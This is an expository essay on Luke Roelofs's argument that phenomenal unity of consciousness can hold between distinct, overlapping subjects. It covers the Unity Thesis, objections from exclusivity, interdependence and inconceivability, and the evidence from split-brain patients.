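# Luke Roelofs on the unity of consciousness within and between subjects

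## What the unity of consciousness is, and why it seems to stop at one subject

The unity of consciousness is the relation that joins a person's experiences at one moment into a single conscious whole. Descartes, Leibniz, Hume, Kant and William James all wrote about it. Analytic philosophers returned to it in the last third of the twentieth century, after decades of neglect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) connects that neglect with the rise of behaviorism and logical atomism. Nearly all of this work concerns the experiences of one individual. In 2016 Luke Roelofs argued that there is no compelling reason why the same relation could not also join the experiences of different individuals.

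### Sharing an owner and being felt together

*The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects* (Roelofs 2016) begins with someone who looks at a screen, hears traffic and thinks back to yesterday, all at once. Each of these experiences has a felt character, or as philosophers usually put it, there is "something it is like" to have it. There is also something it is like to have all three together. If three people in different places each had one of the experiences, each experience would still have its felt character, but nobody would have all three together.

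The three experiences have one owner in the first case and three in the second. Experiences that belong to the same subject have subject unity. The cases also differ in how things feel, since in the first the experiences form one conscious whole. The relation that joins them in this way is called phenomenal unity. In everyday life the two kinds of unity occur together, so it is easy to mistake them for a single fact. Recent work on the topic depends on distinguishing them and treating phenomenal unity as a relation among experiences in its own right.

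A "subject" here is whatever has an experience, whether or not it is a whole person or has a lasting personality. A mouse is a subject if mice feel anything, and half a brain would be one if it had experiences. An "experience" is a token experience, meaning a particular occurrence, so two people with headaches that are exactly alike have two token experiences of one kind.

In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (2003), Tim Bayne and David Chalmers consider several other relations that philosophers have called "unity" before settling on phenomenal unity. They call two experiences objectually unified when the experiences present the same object, as experiences of a book's color and shape do. Experiences are spatially unified when they present things as lying in one space. Neither relation connects all of a person's experiences. A person can feel melancholy while seeing the book, even though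 the melancholy may have no location and nothing to do with the book.

Access unity is harder to tell apart from phenomenal unity. Two conscious states have it when their contents are jointly available for report, reasoning and the control of behavior. Bayne and Chalmers illustrate how it can fail with an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds, then played a tone to indicate which row to report. Viewers got about 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row was chosen, but only about 4.5 of the twelve when they had to report the whole display. The natural reading is that they had access to any one row but not to all three together. Yet there was plausibly still something it was like to see the whole display, however hazy the letters looked. Bayne and Chalmers allow for other readings of the result, since the act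 of reporting might itself destroy the access. But a mind could clearly work in the way they describe, so a limit on what a person can report or use does not show that the person's experience is disunified.

### The Unity Thesis and its converse

Bayne and Chalmers organize their discussion around what they call the Unity Thesis: necessarily, all the conscious states that a subject has at a given time are unified. If "unified" means subject unity, the thesis is true by definition and uninformative about consciousness, because it means only that one subject's experiences belong to that subject. If "unified" means phenomenal unity, the thesis is the substantive claim, which could be false, that whenever a subject has several experiences at once, there is something it is like for that subject to have them all together.

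Bayne and Chalmers argue that this claim is not empty. If I see a book and feel a pain, I am trivially in the combined state of seeing a book and feeling a pain, but they say it is a further question whether that combined state has a felt character of its own. Some philosophers have taken seriously the possibility that it does not. Susan Hurley, for example, discussed partial unity, in which one experience is unified with each of two others that are not unified with each other. A subject like that would have felt states but no single overall way that things felt.

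The main argument for the thesis is that nobody seems able to imagine a counterexample, in which someone has two experiences at once but there is no way it feels to have both. Bayne and Chalmers take this difficulty as some evidence that such a case is impossible. They concede that the evidence is not conclusive, since there may be possible situations that no human could imagine, and they say they are not certain the thesis is true. Hurley argued that if partial unity has no overall feel, we should expect to fail when we try to imagine it from the inside, so the failure is no evidence against it.

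The Unity Thesis says that if experiences belong to a single subject, they are phenomenally unified. Its converse says that if experiences are phenomenally unified, they belong to a single subject. The thesis does not entail its converse, so a philosopher could accept the first and leave the second open. According to Roelofs, philosophers had argued at length about whether one subject's experience could be disunified, but had entirely neglected the possibility that unity might extend across subjects. Roelofs calls this possibility between-subjects unity, meaning phenomenal unity between experiences that belong to distinct subjects. Distinct subjects are not identical, but they may overlap.

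Roelofs suspects that unity between subjects had seemed too obviously impossible to discuss. It is reasonable to wonder how the relation that unifies my experiences with one another could also unify them with an experience I do not have, but this puzzlement is not yet an argument. Defining a subject as whatever has all the experiences unified with a given one would not settle the matter either. That definition would imply that unified experiences always belong to a single subject, but the disagreement would only move to whether everything that has experiences is a subject in this sense.

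### Subsumption and ownership

Two principles make the puzzle more precise. The first concerns what phenomenal unity involves. When I see a book while feeling a pain, there is something it is like to do both, and it is natural to suppose that this joint character belongs to a further experience that includes the other two. Bayne and Chalmers call this relation subsumption. When one experience subsumes another, what it is like to have the second is an aspect of what it is like to have the first, and anyone who has the first thereby has the second. An experience that subsumed all of a subject's experiences at a time would be that subject's total conscious state.

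Bayne and Chalmers leave subsumption partly intuitive, but they give it a definite logic:

- Every experience subsumes itself.
- If A subsumes B and B subsumes A, then A and B are the same experience.
- If A subsumes B and B subsumes C, then A subsumes C.

The first of these rules blocks a regress. If C subsumes A and B, it also subsumes itself, so no further experience is needed to unify C with A. Without the rule, C and A might seem to need a further experience to unify them, that experience and C would need another, and so on without end.

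Philosophers disagree about whether subsumption explains unity. Barry Dainton treats the togetherness of experiences as a basic relation that can't be analysed further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Christopher Hill, who introspects and finds no experience that encompasses all the others. Michael Tye holds that a person has only one experience at a time, so there are no separate experiences for a unity relation to join. Roelofs has to reject Tye's view, but does not need subsumption to explain unity. The paper relies only on the weaker claim that wherever there is phenomenal unity, there is also a subsuming experience. Roelofs finds this hard to deny, because if there were nothing it was like to have experiences together, the relation between them would hardly count as unity.

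The other principle, which Roelofs calls the Ownership Principle, is that every experience has a subject who experiences it. James said much the same about thoughts in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), though he was cautious. He said we never experience a thought that is nobody's, so we can't find out whether there are any. Roelofs thinks the principle nearly follows from the meaning of "experience", since if there is a way it feels to undergo an experience, then something undergoes it. The principle is much more plausible for thin subjects than for rich ones, because a momentary sensation hardly needs an owner with a stable psychology.

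Together, the two principles imply one reading of the converse, that whenever two experiences are unified, at least one subject has both. This leaves open whether other subjects also have either experience, and Roelofs bases the defense of between-subjects unity on that possibility.

### The intuition that minds do not combine

Most people would close the gap without noticing it, and Roelofs connects this with a very old picture of the mind. On this picture, minds are simple, in that no mind has other minds as parts, and isolated, in that no mind overlaps another or shares its experiences. Roelofs calls the resistance to composite minds Anti-Combination. The blog post *Why Think About Composite Subjectivity?*, written to introduce the later book *Combining Minds* (2019), states it exactly, as the claim that a subject's experiential properties cannot be mere combinations of the experiential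 properties of other subjects that compose it. Something is a mere combination if its parts and the relations among them fully ground and fully explain it. Anti-Combination therefore allows a conscious whole to have conscious parts, so long as the consciousness of the whole is something over and above theirs.

Descartes wrote in 1641 that he could distinguish no parts in himself when he considered himself as a thinking thing. He concluded that the mind is not material, since everything material has parts. The weak point is the first step, because a mind may have parts that it cannot distinguish through introspection.

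Kant restated the thought in a form that does not rely on introspection, though he did so in order to criticize it. In the second paralogism of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he set out the argument that representations divided among different beings "never constitute a whole thought", so whatever thinks must be simple. Roelofs quotes the line as a clear statement of the case for Anti-Combination. Kant used the word "paralogism" for a faulty inference. The inference here is from the bare concept of the subject, which contains no multiplicity, to the absolute unity of the subject itself. He thought the illusion behind such inferences would keep tormenting even people who had seen through it.

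James gave the intuition its most memorable example. He imagined twelve men, each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether they stand in a row or are jammed together, and however hard each thinks of his word, James held that there will be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere. Later in the same book he called the gaps between the thoughts of different minds "the most absolute breaches in nature", and added that neither nearness nor similarity could fuse thoughts across them. The example is persuasive about the twelve men but less so as a general proof, because it relates them only by closeness in space and time, and nobody supposes that those relations unify one person's experiences. James later gave up the conclusion, and in lectures published in 1909 he judged it probable that human minds belong to some wider consciousness.

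Modern theories that do without immaterial souls often still rule out minds composed of other minds. Hilary Putnam, who proposed in the 1960s that mental states are functional states of an organism, added the condition that a being capable of pain must not have parts that are separately capable of it, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single being in pain. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory likewise forbids conscious systems to overlap. Roelofs sees the same intuition behind Thomas Nagel's difficulty saying how many minds a split-brain patient has. Leidenhag, in a review of *Combining Minds*, calls the opposition to combination an almost universal orthodoxy in Western philosophy of mind.

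Supporters of the orthodoxy have often argued that a mind is unified and that no collection of distinct subjects could account for this unity, however the subjects were related. The argument has to rule out every possible relation among subjects, so between-subjects unity would be a counterexample. If the experiences of several subjects could be related to one another as my experience of the screen is related to my experience of the traffic, that relation could account for the unity of the whole the subjects compose.

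### What depends on the answer

If between-subjects unity is possible, then perhaps a group such as a nation or a company has a unified consciousness exactly when its members' experiences are phenomenally unified with one another. Between-subjects unity also matters for panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout matter (even in solitary elementary particles, as Schwitzgebel (2021) puts it in a review of *Combining Minds*). Panpsychists have to explain how the consciousness of countless tiny subjects could amount to that of a human being, and between-subjects unity is a candidate for the relation that would do it. It also bears on the dispute over whether a conscious field is built up from its component experiences or whether the components are mere abstractions from the field. If between-subjects unity is impossible, no subject could have one component by itself while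 that component remained unified with the rest, and in this sense the whole would be prior to its components. If it is possible, a component could make up some subject's entire experience while remaining unified with the rest. Roelofs offers this to make one part of the dispute precise and does not claim to resolve all of it.

Roelofs took a doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2015 and is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of Texas at Arlington, according to its *Faculty & Staff Directory*. The 2016 paper, in *Philosophical Studies*, defends the possibility of unity between subjects. Anyone who calls this impossible needs a reason, so Roelofs tries to answer three that a critic might give, which concern subsumption, the way unified experiences color one another, and the difficulty of imagining such a case. The paper does not argue that any two actual people have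 unified experiences, and it mentions split-brain patients only as one place where the idea might apply. Roelofs leaves a general theory of how subjects could compose other subjects to other work. Roelofs also accepts a substantial restriction, that between-subjects unity is probably possible only where some of the subjects involved overlap, as a whole overlaps its parts.

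## Roelofs's argument that unity can hold between subjects

The three objections are in order of decreasing precision. The first is a short proof that between-subjects unity is contradictory, and the last is that nobody can picture it. Many philosophers would reject one or another of the assumptions behind these objections. Roelofs accepts most of the assumptions for the sake of argument, to show that between-subjects unity is possible even if they are true.

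### Subsumption and the sharing of experiences

The proof uses the two principles from the previous section, that whenever two experiences are unified a further experience subsumes them both, and that every experience has a subject. It adds the Exclusivity Principle, which Roelofs takes from Dainton, that an experience belonging to one subject does not belong to any other subject at the same time. Suppose that two distinct subjects, S1 and S2, have distinct experiences, e1 and e2, and that e1 and e2 are phenomenally unified.

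1. Since e1 and e2 are unified, some experience e3 subsumes them both.
2. Since every experience has a subject, some subject S3 has e3.
3. Anyone who has an experience has whatever it subsumes, so S3 has e1 and e2.
4. By the Exclusivity Principle, e1 has only one subject, so S3 is S1. Likewise e2 has only one subject, so S3 is S2.
5. Therefore S1 is S2, although we supposed that they were distinct.

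The argument is valid, so a defender of between-subjects unity has to reject a premise. If subsumption is false, e3 need not exist. If ownership is false, e3 could exist without belonging to any subject. If exclusivity is false, S3 could share e1 with S1 and e2 with S2 and still be distinct from both.

Roelofs takes the last option, partly because the other two principles are so plausible. The choice is also strategic, because if nobody had e3, the unity between S1 and S2 could never explain the unified consciousness of a whole that they composed, and Anti-Combination would be left unrefuted. This second reason is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know whether the relation is possible, since any of the three options would do for that purpose. Roelofs's choice implies that wherever there is unity between subjects, at least one subject has both experiences, though S1 and S2 each have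 only one.

According to the Exclusivity Principle, no subject shares an experience with "another" subject, but Roelofs points out that "another" is ambiguous. It could mean any distinct subject, including one that overlaps the first, as a person overlaps their brain, or only a discrete subject, which has no part in common with the first. Strong exclusivity rules out shared experiences between any two distinct subjects, while weak exclusivity rules them out only between discrete subjects. The proof needs the strong version, because S3 might be a whole that has S1 and S2 as parts.

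One argument for the strong version concerns how to count experiences. A token experience is an instance of a property, such as feeling a certain pain. A natural way to tell instances apart is by the property, the thing that has it and the time. If subjects are the things that have experiences, then two subjects' experiences must be distinct, however alike they are.

Roelofs answers that this way of counting goes wrong for ordinary objects whenever one is part of another. A car with a scratched roof is scratched, but there is only one scratch. When a person's liver metabolizes alcohol, so does the person, and there is one process. If conjoined twins share a liver, both metabolize alcohol through a single process. Counting separately also produces absurd totals. If a person's head, torso and four limbs weigh 10 kg each, the person weighs 60 kg, but someone who added the person's weight to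 the weights of the parts would expect the scale to read 120 kg. Roelofs suggests that we could instead identify an instance by a set of bearers that all overlap one another, or by its smallest or largest bearer. Any of these rules would let a whole share an experience with its parts.

The weight example shows that a whole's weight is not something added to the weights of its parts, but a 60 kg person and their 10 kg arm do not share one instance of any particular weight. The scratch and liver examples come closer to what Roelofs needs, but an opponent can say that the car has a second, derivative instance of being scratched, and that we sensibly ignore derivative instances when we count. This reply preserves strong exclusivity but requires duplicates. If S3 had S1 as a part, S3 would have its own copy of e1, which might differ from the original only in whose it was.

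Siddharth (2024), in *Are Composite Subjects Possible?*, questions whether physical objects are a fair comparison at all. Mereological nihilists hold that, strictly speaking, there are no cars, only particles arranged in the way we call a car, so there is no car to share a scratch with its roof. Siddharth directs the point at later work by Roelofs and Philip Goff, but it applies equally to the 2016 paper. This is a drastic defense of exclusivity, since it requires denying that cars and livers exist, and Siddharth does not go as far as endorsing nihilism in the paper.

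The other argument for strong exclusivity appeals to privacy. Anyone can in principle examine a rock, but only I seem able to know my headache directly. If having an experience lets a subject know it directly, then two subjects who shared an experience could both know it directly, and it would no longer be private. Roelofs again distinguishes a strong version, which says that two distinct subjects can never directly know the same experience, from a weak version, which says this only of discrete subjects. If a brain and one of its hemispheres were both subjects and shared an experience, both could know it directly, but no outsider could. Physical facts would still be public in a much stronger sense. Roelofs's 2015 doctoral thesis had already relied on this answer, and *Combining Minds* keeps it. According to Leidenhag, the book pairs weak privacy with a similarly weakened independence, so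 that one subject's consciousness can be grounded in another's if the two overlap.

Siddharth objects that weak privacy sets the original intuition aside without refuting it. Human subjects are the only ones we know directly, and they seem indivisible and private. Siddharth thinks we should trust these intuitions until someone offers a positive conception of a subject that violates them. This reverses the burden of proof, which Roelofs places on whoever says something is impossible. Siddharth admits that the intuitions have no rigorous defense, and that relying on them invites the charge of begging the question.

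Everyday experience probably doesn't support strong privacy over weak privacy either. Other people are discrete from me, so on both versions I will never feel their headaches. To choose between the versions, I would have to know whether some part of me has experiences and, if so, whether I share them. It isn't obvious that I can learn either of these things by introspection. An opponent can consistently keep strong privacy, but only as an extra assumption about overlapping subjects.

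Weak exclusivity limits between-subjects unity to cases of overlap. S3 has to share e1 with S1 and e2 with S2, so it must overlap both. Roelofs takes S3 to be a composite subject with both as parts. S1 and S2 need not overlap each other. Roelofs imagines two people whose brains have been implanted with radio transmitters that unify some of their experiences. The two people would still be discrete, and neither would have the other's experiences. But the pair, or some larger group containing both, would have to be or become a conscious subject.

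Many readers will find this hard to accept, since a radio link between two people seems a strange way to create a third subject. Leidenhag's account of the book makes it sound a little less extravagant. On that account, when the book discusses persons who gradually fuse, it treats the consciousness of the parts and that of the whole as two aspects of the same thing, and not the whole as a "third" mind that their cooperation creates. A reader who is still unconvinced can reject ownership, in which case e3 occurs but nobody has it.

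All of this assumes that subjects can overlap. Siddharth objects that Goff and Roelofs defend sharing only on the condition that overlap is possible, and never show that it is. The 2016 paper has the same limit, since Roelofs claims there only that the unity relation itself is no obstacle. Someone with an independent argument against overlap, such as Hedda Hassel Mørch's, could therefore accept weak exclusivity and still deny that unity can hold between subjects.

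### Interdependence and the red and blue subjects

Experiences often feel different when they occur with other experiences. For example, a black disc with a wedge missing looks like a whole disc partly hidden by a white triangle when it is arranged in the right way with two others. Moods seem to affect sensations in a similar way, and some philosophers hold that the character of every experience in a conscious field depends on all the others.

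Pierfrancesco Basile uses this to argue that subjects with different total experiences can't share any experience. Roelofs reconstructs the argument from two principles that Basile attributes to James. The first is that how an experience feels is essential to it, so one experience cannot feel two ways. The second is that how it feels depends on the experiences that accompany it. Suppose a whole shares an experience with one of its parts but also has experiences the part lacks. The shared experience will reflect those other experiences for the whole, but it seems that it will feel to the part as it would without them. The same experience would then feel two ways, contradicting the first principle. A parallel argument applies to S1 and S2. Because e1 is unified with e2, it must reflect e2, but because S1 does not have e2, it seems that e1 must also feel as it would without e2.

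Sam Coleman argues for a similar conclusion with an example about color. One subject experiences only blue, another experiences only red, and together they supposedly compose a larger subject who experiences both. Coleman says that if the larger subject contained both points of view, it would have to experience blue to the exclusion of everything else and also red to the exclusion of everything else, but it would experience neither color that way. Coleman allows that two subjects might share the colors themselves, perhaps by telepathy, and denies only that their perspectives could combine. This concession does not help Roelofs, who counts the perspective as an aspect of the token experience.

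Roelofs replies that these arguments rest on confusing phenomenal unity with subject unity. The disc and the triangle give us reason to think that an experience takes some of its character from the experiences with which it is phenomenally unified. The arguments need a different claim, that it takes some of its character from whatever other experiences its subject has. In everyday life we don't need to choose between these claims, because the same experiences satisfy both descriptions. In the disputed case, different experiences satisfy them. Since e2 is unified with e1, it affects how e1 feels, whether or not S1 has e2. So e1 has the same character for every subject who has it.

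An opponent could adopt the claim about subject unity outright, but would then need evidence for it, and the familiar examples all concern relations between experiences. The claim also has the odd implication that if one subject could have two experiences that were not unified, each would still have to alter the other.

The same diagnosis applies to the red and blue subjects. Once they compose a unified whole, the red subject still experiences only red, but the red no longer feels as though it excluded everything else. Coleman's phrase "to the exclusion of" can mean either that a subject does not experience blue or that its red feels exclusive. The first poses no problem, because parts can lack what the whole has. Roelofs compares a house that contains asbestos although some of its parts do not. The second would be a problem, but it does not follow from the first.

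Coleman anticipates and rejects the suggestion that combining might change the component perspectives. If the two original subjects survive, there will be three actual experiencings, and Coleman cannot imagine the larger subject's unified point of view comprising the other two. Roelofs agrees that there are three subjects with three perspectives, but cannot find an argument that the third does not comprise the others. The dispute is no longer about how the colors feel. If Coleman means that each subject must have an experiencing that no other subject has, this is strong exclusivity again. If Coleman means that perspectives can't have perspectives as parts, this is close to the Anti-Combination intuition that Roelofs is questioning. Siddharth sides with Coleman by giving the intuition priority, but doesn't explain why one perspective must exclude another.

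Roelofs's reply limits what some panpsychists can claim. If the character of an experience is essential to it, and unification changes that character, then the red subject may survive the combination, but its red experience afterward is not the one it had before. A panpsychist who accepts both principles therefore can't say that human consciousness consists of the very experiences that particles would have had in isolation.

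Some philosophers go further and conclude from interdependence that there are no component experiences, which leads to Tye's one-experience view. Roelofs does not refute that view, but argues that interdependence does not require us to adopt it, because distinct experiences can affect one another's character.

### What one side of the relation would feel like

If Roelofs is right so far, S1 has an experience that reflects another experience S1 does not have, and it is hard to say what this would be like. Roelofs adopts a distinction that Bayne takes from James Van Cleve. Something is strongly inconceivable if it strikes us as impossible, and weakly inconceivable if we merely cannot see that it is possible. Bayne holds that weak inconceivability casts "a significant degree of suspicion" on partial unity, and a critic could say the same of between-subjects unity. Readers who feel no need to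 imagine what a theory describes can ignore this objection, but Roelofs takes it seriously and proposes a positive description.

The description comes from ordinary perception. When I look at a coffee cup, I see only the front, but I see it as the front of something that also has a back. I am aware of the back indirectly, and aware that I do not see it as I see the front. Roelofs calls this co-presentation, a term from the phenomenological tradition of Husserl and Merleau-Ponty. The front is the revealed aspect and the back is the concealed aspect. Co-presentation can be more or less informative. I can learn a good deal about the size and shape of the back of a cup from seeing its front, but very little about a vast creature from glimpsing part of it moving past a window at night.

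Roelofs proposes that S1 would similarly experience e1 as the revealed aspect of something that has e2 as a concealed aspect. S1 would not have e2 but would be indirectly aware of it, as immediately as we are aware of our own experiences.

This requires that an experience can be co-presented, and Roelofs thinks this happens often. We see the anger in someone's face without inferring it, but we take the anger to be felt only by them. In between-subjects unity, another person's experience would be co-presented with one's own, as the anger is with the face. Roelofs's closest model is a parent or teacher whose outlook we know so well that we can't consider anything without thinking of how they would see it. But this awareness comes from a simulation in our own heads and could continue after the other person had died, whereas in real unity it would come from a present flow of information.

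Some philosophers say that we are aware only of what our experiences present to us, never of the experiences themselves. Roelofs does not try to settle this, and assumes that we are aware of our experiences in whatever sense we are aware of their unity. If these philosophers are right, what S1's experience presents would indicate what S2's experience presents.

A harder problem arises because Roelofs takes unity to be the same relation within one subject as between two, so the description has to fit both. When I see a screen and hear traffic, my visual experience would have to indicate the sound as something not given, although I hear it. Roelofs replies that co-presentation indicates only that the concealed aspect is not given through this experience, so it may still be given to me through another. If I put a mirror behind the cup, I can without contradiction see its back in the mirror and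 still see the cup itself as having a hidden back. In the same way, my experiences could each indicate the others while I have them all.

The mirror shows that the description is consistent, but not that ordinary unity feels like this. Few people who see a screen while hearing traffic would say that the sound seems like a hidden aspect of something the sight reveals. An opponent can therefore reject the description, which would revive the suspicion about unimaginability, though that suspicion is much weaker than a proof of impossibility.

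Even if the description is right, it covers only how the relation would feel. Roelofs says it does not give necessary and sufficient conditions for the relation to hold. Those conditions might include causal links, such as each subject being aware of the other's experience because the other is having it. The case of the absorbed teacher shows why more is needed, since a similar feeling could occur with no other subject involved.

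*Combining Minds* says more about the conditions. Leidenhag reports that it develops four theories of how subjects combine, for different views of the mind. The theory for panpsychists treats phenomenal unity as primitive, while the one for pure functionalists reduces it to other forms of unity, such as causal interdependence and access. In the chapter Leidenhag found hardest to follow, "phenomenal binding" superimposes the conscious field of each part onto the others. This would feel like co-presentation from the inside and would probably look like integrated information from the outside. Leidenhag notes that most of the book's arguments rely on conceptual analysis and thought experiments. These methods suit the book's stated aim of showing that there are consistent and plausible ways for minds to combine, and Leidenhag judges that it succeeds.

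We may also be able to form the idea without describing how one side would feel. Goff argued that we cannot conceive of a relation between subjects as subjects, because each of us can introspect only one. Miller (2017), in *Forming a Positive Concept of the Phenomenal Bonding Relation for Constitutive Panpsychism*, replies that introspecting two subjects would be sufficient for forming the concept but is not necessary. We learn what "earlier than" means from events close together, such as flicking a switch and hearing the kettle boil, and then apply it to the French Revolution and Waterloo. Miller suggests that we can similarly extend our concept of phenomenal unity from the experiences of one subject to those of several, as long as no contradiction results.

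Siddharth objects that every known example of the relation joins qualities within one subject, so the extension assumes what is in dispute. The step is larger than the one from kettles to battles, because it removes a condition that every known instance has met. Miller's method works only if there is no hidden contradiction, and Miller cites Roelofs's replies to the three objections to support this claim.

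## Split-brain patients and twins joined at the brain

Two kinds of case make it harder to assume that phenomenal unity stays within one subject. After surgeons disconnect the two halves of a patient's brain, the patient sometimes behaves as if one body contained two subjects. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose brains are linked, sometimes behave as if they shared a single sensation.

### The surgery and the keyring experiment

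Each hemisphere of the brain can support consciousness without the other, since people who lose one remain lucid. Normally the two exchange information through the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibers. Since the late 1930s surgeons have cut this bundle in some people with severe epilepsy, to keep seizures from spreading. Surgeons sometimes also cut smaller connections between the hemispheres, but they always leave the brainstem intact.

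Patients function surprisingly well afterward. Bayne (2008) notes in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* that they can drive and hold down jobs, and that early researchers could not detect any impairment. Patients behave oddly when an experimenter gets information to only one hemisphere, which is possible because each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people the left hemisphere also controls speech.

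Roelofs describes the standard example in a post on the iCog blog. An experimenter flashes the word "keyring" so that "key" reaches only the right hemisphere and "ring" only the left. The patient reports seeing "ring" and denies seeing "key" or "keyring". But the patient's left hand picks out a key and the right hand picks out a ring, and neither picks out a keyring.

Bayne thinks it unlikely that the right hemisphere guides the left hand without any experience of the word, because that hemisphere can do far more complex things than the automatic behavior psychologists usually count as unconscious. In one study, it identified test items and responded to them emotionally about as well as the left hemisphere did. Its inability to speak doesn't prove that it is unconscious, since infants are conscious and can't speak either.

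In a stranger demonstration, experimenters showed a digit to the right hemisphere of a patient known as Joe. Joe guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to correct each guess until he said the right number. This looks like one agent giving hints to another, but de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, point out that Joe may have already known the answer and had trouble saying it, in which case the procedure simply helped him find the word.

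### How divided the patients are

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the textbook picture in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They studied two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum had been completely cut. According to Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, they ran five experiments, all many years after the surgery. Shapes or pictures appeared on one side of a screen, and the patient located or identified them by speaking or using either hand. In other trials, the patient had to compare items on opposite sides.

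The patients could not make these comparisons, which agrees with the older findings. But they noticed items anywhere in the visual field and recognized their location, orientation and identity well above chance, whichever way they responded. The same was true when the patients were highly confident, which the researchers took as a sign that they had consciously seen the item. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery divides perception without creating two perceivers.

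Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that the hemispheres might be passing each other hints. For example, one hemisphere could learn from a tiny movement of the eyes or face where the other had seen something. They cite an earlier patient, L.B., who could name digits from 2 to 9 that only his right hemisphere had seen, but took longer for larger digits. L.B. admitted to counting silently until one number "stood out". Pinto and colleagues had argued against such hints by noting that responses with the "wrong" hand were not significantly slower. Volz and colleagues countered that the patients had had years of practice, that a hemisphere can sometimes control the hand on its own side, and that Pinto's team had not reported reaction times for the spoken answers. The two teams also describe the results differently. Volz and colleagues say that a patient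 who had to answer through the hemisphere that had not seen an item could report where it was but not what it was.

More recent patients fit the older account better. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. When an experimenter touched one of their fingers, they could usually indicate the place with the same hand (in 7 of 8, 26 of 26 and 3 of 4 trials), but they did no better than chance at indicating the matching place on the other hand (3 of 8, 4 of 30 and 0 of 3). One of them insisted that she felt nothing when an object was in her left hand, although that hand could locate touches accurately. The numbers are small, and these patients were tested between six months and three years after surgery, so they may not yet have learned whatever Pinto's patients had learned.

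The fourth patient, B.T., surprisingly showed no disconnection on any task some six years after surgery that left about a centimeter of the corpus callosum intact at the back. He scored 10 out of 10 on the touch test both within and between hands. Bekir and colleagues suspect that even a small remnant lets the brain reorganize itself, provided the remnant is above some threshold. If so, the number of fibers a surgeon cuts does not reliably predict how divided the patient's behavior will be.

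None of these experiments measures phenomenal unity directly. *Consciousness after split-brain surgery* (2021) distinguishes the unity of an agent from the unity of experience, and Pinto's results mainly concern the unity of an agent. Two subjects could cooperate in controlling a body, and one subject in full control might have experiences that were not felt together. In their review, de Haan and colleagues, including Pinto, Volz, Bayne and the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, concluded that the evidence could not yet settle whether consciousness is split, and that the answer might not be a simple yes or no.

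### One stream, two, or something in between

Schechter argues in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* that split-brain patients have two conscious minds, but she does not conclude that they are two people. Salisbury (2023) explains in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective* that Schechter distinguishes persons from minds, so on her view one person can have two minds. This makes the keyring experiment easy to understand, because one mind sees "key" and the other sees "ring".

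Some information still crosses between the hemispheres, which is harder to explain. The patient N.G. could match a pattern she felt with her left hand to one in her right visual field, but not the reverse. Most patients can also tell whether two line segments on opposite sides of the visual field would meet if extended. A defender of two streams can say that each stream has its own copy of the information. Bayne objects that one subject can't have two experiences with the same content at the same time, at least on the usual way of telling experiences apart. But this objection assumes that the patient is a single subject, so it doesn't apply if each hemisphere is a separate subject.

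Bayne prefers a model on which a single stream of consciousness switches between the hemispheres. The model comes from the neuropsychologist Jerre Levy. Levy and colleagues showed patients composite pictures, such as a face made from halves of two different faces. The patients nearly always gave one response, and the other hemisphere gave no sign of disagreeing or even of having seen anything. Bayne infers that consciousness usually follows attention to one hemisphere at a time. On this view, the patient in the keyring experiment is conscious of "key" and "ring" at different moments, and rapid switching makes the two experiences look simultaneous.

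If this is right, it is odd that patients rarely notice the switches. Bayne compares them with people who neglect one side of space after brain damage and are unaware of what they miss. In one study, such people imagined standing in the cathedral square in Milan and left out the buildings on their left. When they imagined the view from the opposite end, they named the missing buildings and left out the ones they had just listed, without seeing any problem. Volz and colleagues cite experiments that raise a more serious difficulty. Split-brain patients remembered two visual sequences at once, one in each half of the visual field, while people with intact brains could not. Bayne could reply that some of this processing is unconscious, but the result is easier to explain if both hemispheres are conscious together.

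In earlier work with Chalmers, Bayne suggested instead that the patient does experience "key" and "ring" together but cannot use the combined content, much as Sperling's viewers could not report all the letters they saw. By 2008 Bayne had come to doubt this. Sperling's viewers said they had seen more than they could report, but split-brain patients do not say this. A general limit on how much the patient can process at once also fails to explain why the patient fails at some tasks and not others, since picking out a ring with the left hand is no harder than picking out a key.

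Michael Lockwood takes the mixed evidence at face value. In his partial unity model, the patient's experiences of "key" and "ring" are each unified with some third experience, but not with each other. The third experience might be a mood that depends on structures the surgery leaves whole. Bayne admits that the experimental data favor this model over two separate streams. He objects that partial unity seems inconceivable, because two experiences each felt together with a third must surely be felt together with each other. Salisbury defends the model as a live option and thinks philosophers have neglected it because it is counterintuitive, not because there is strong evidence against it. Schechter points out that nobody can imagine having two separate streams either, so a failure of imagination does not favor the two-stream view.

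### Nagel's regress and Roelofs's answer

Nagel had already seen in 1971 that the two-mind reading might lead to more and more minds. Outside the laboratory a split-brain patient behaves like one person. If the patient nevertheless has two minds, perhaps everyone does, and we fail to notice because they usually run in parallel. Surgery or injury can also separate abilities within a hemisphere, such as vision and speech, so each hemisphere might contain several cooperating minds. "Where is one to stop?" Nagel asked, and took the lack of an answer as a reason to reject the reading.

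Roelofs accepts the regress. In the iCog post, which appeared before the 2016 paper, Roelofs proposes that the hemispheres are conscious, and that the brain they compose is conscious in virtue of their consciousness and the relations between them. Each hemisphere is in turn composed of smaller conscious parts. The relations between the hemispheres ordinarily make the whole brain's consciousness well unified, but in the split-brain experiments they make it less unified. Nagel's question then has no embarrassing answer, for the same reason that nobody has to choose between saying that a person has one brain and that they have billions of neurons.

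The comparison answers the regress objection, but it does not show that the smaller minds exist. Brains clearly contain neurons, but it is not obvious that a hemisphere in an intact brain has experiences. Roelofs is more guarded in *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, a post on The Brains Blog about *Combining Minds*. There Roelofs is happy to accept that each hemisphere is conscious, but says that the theory does not require it and claims no expertise on which parts of the brain are conscious.

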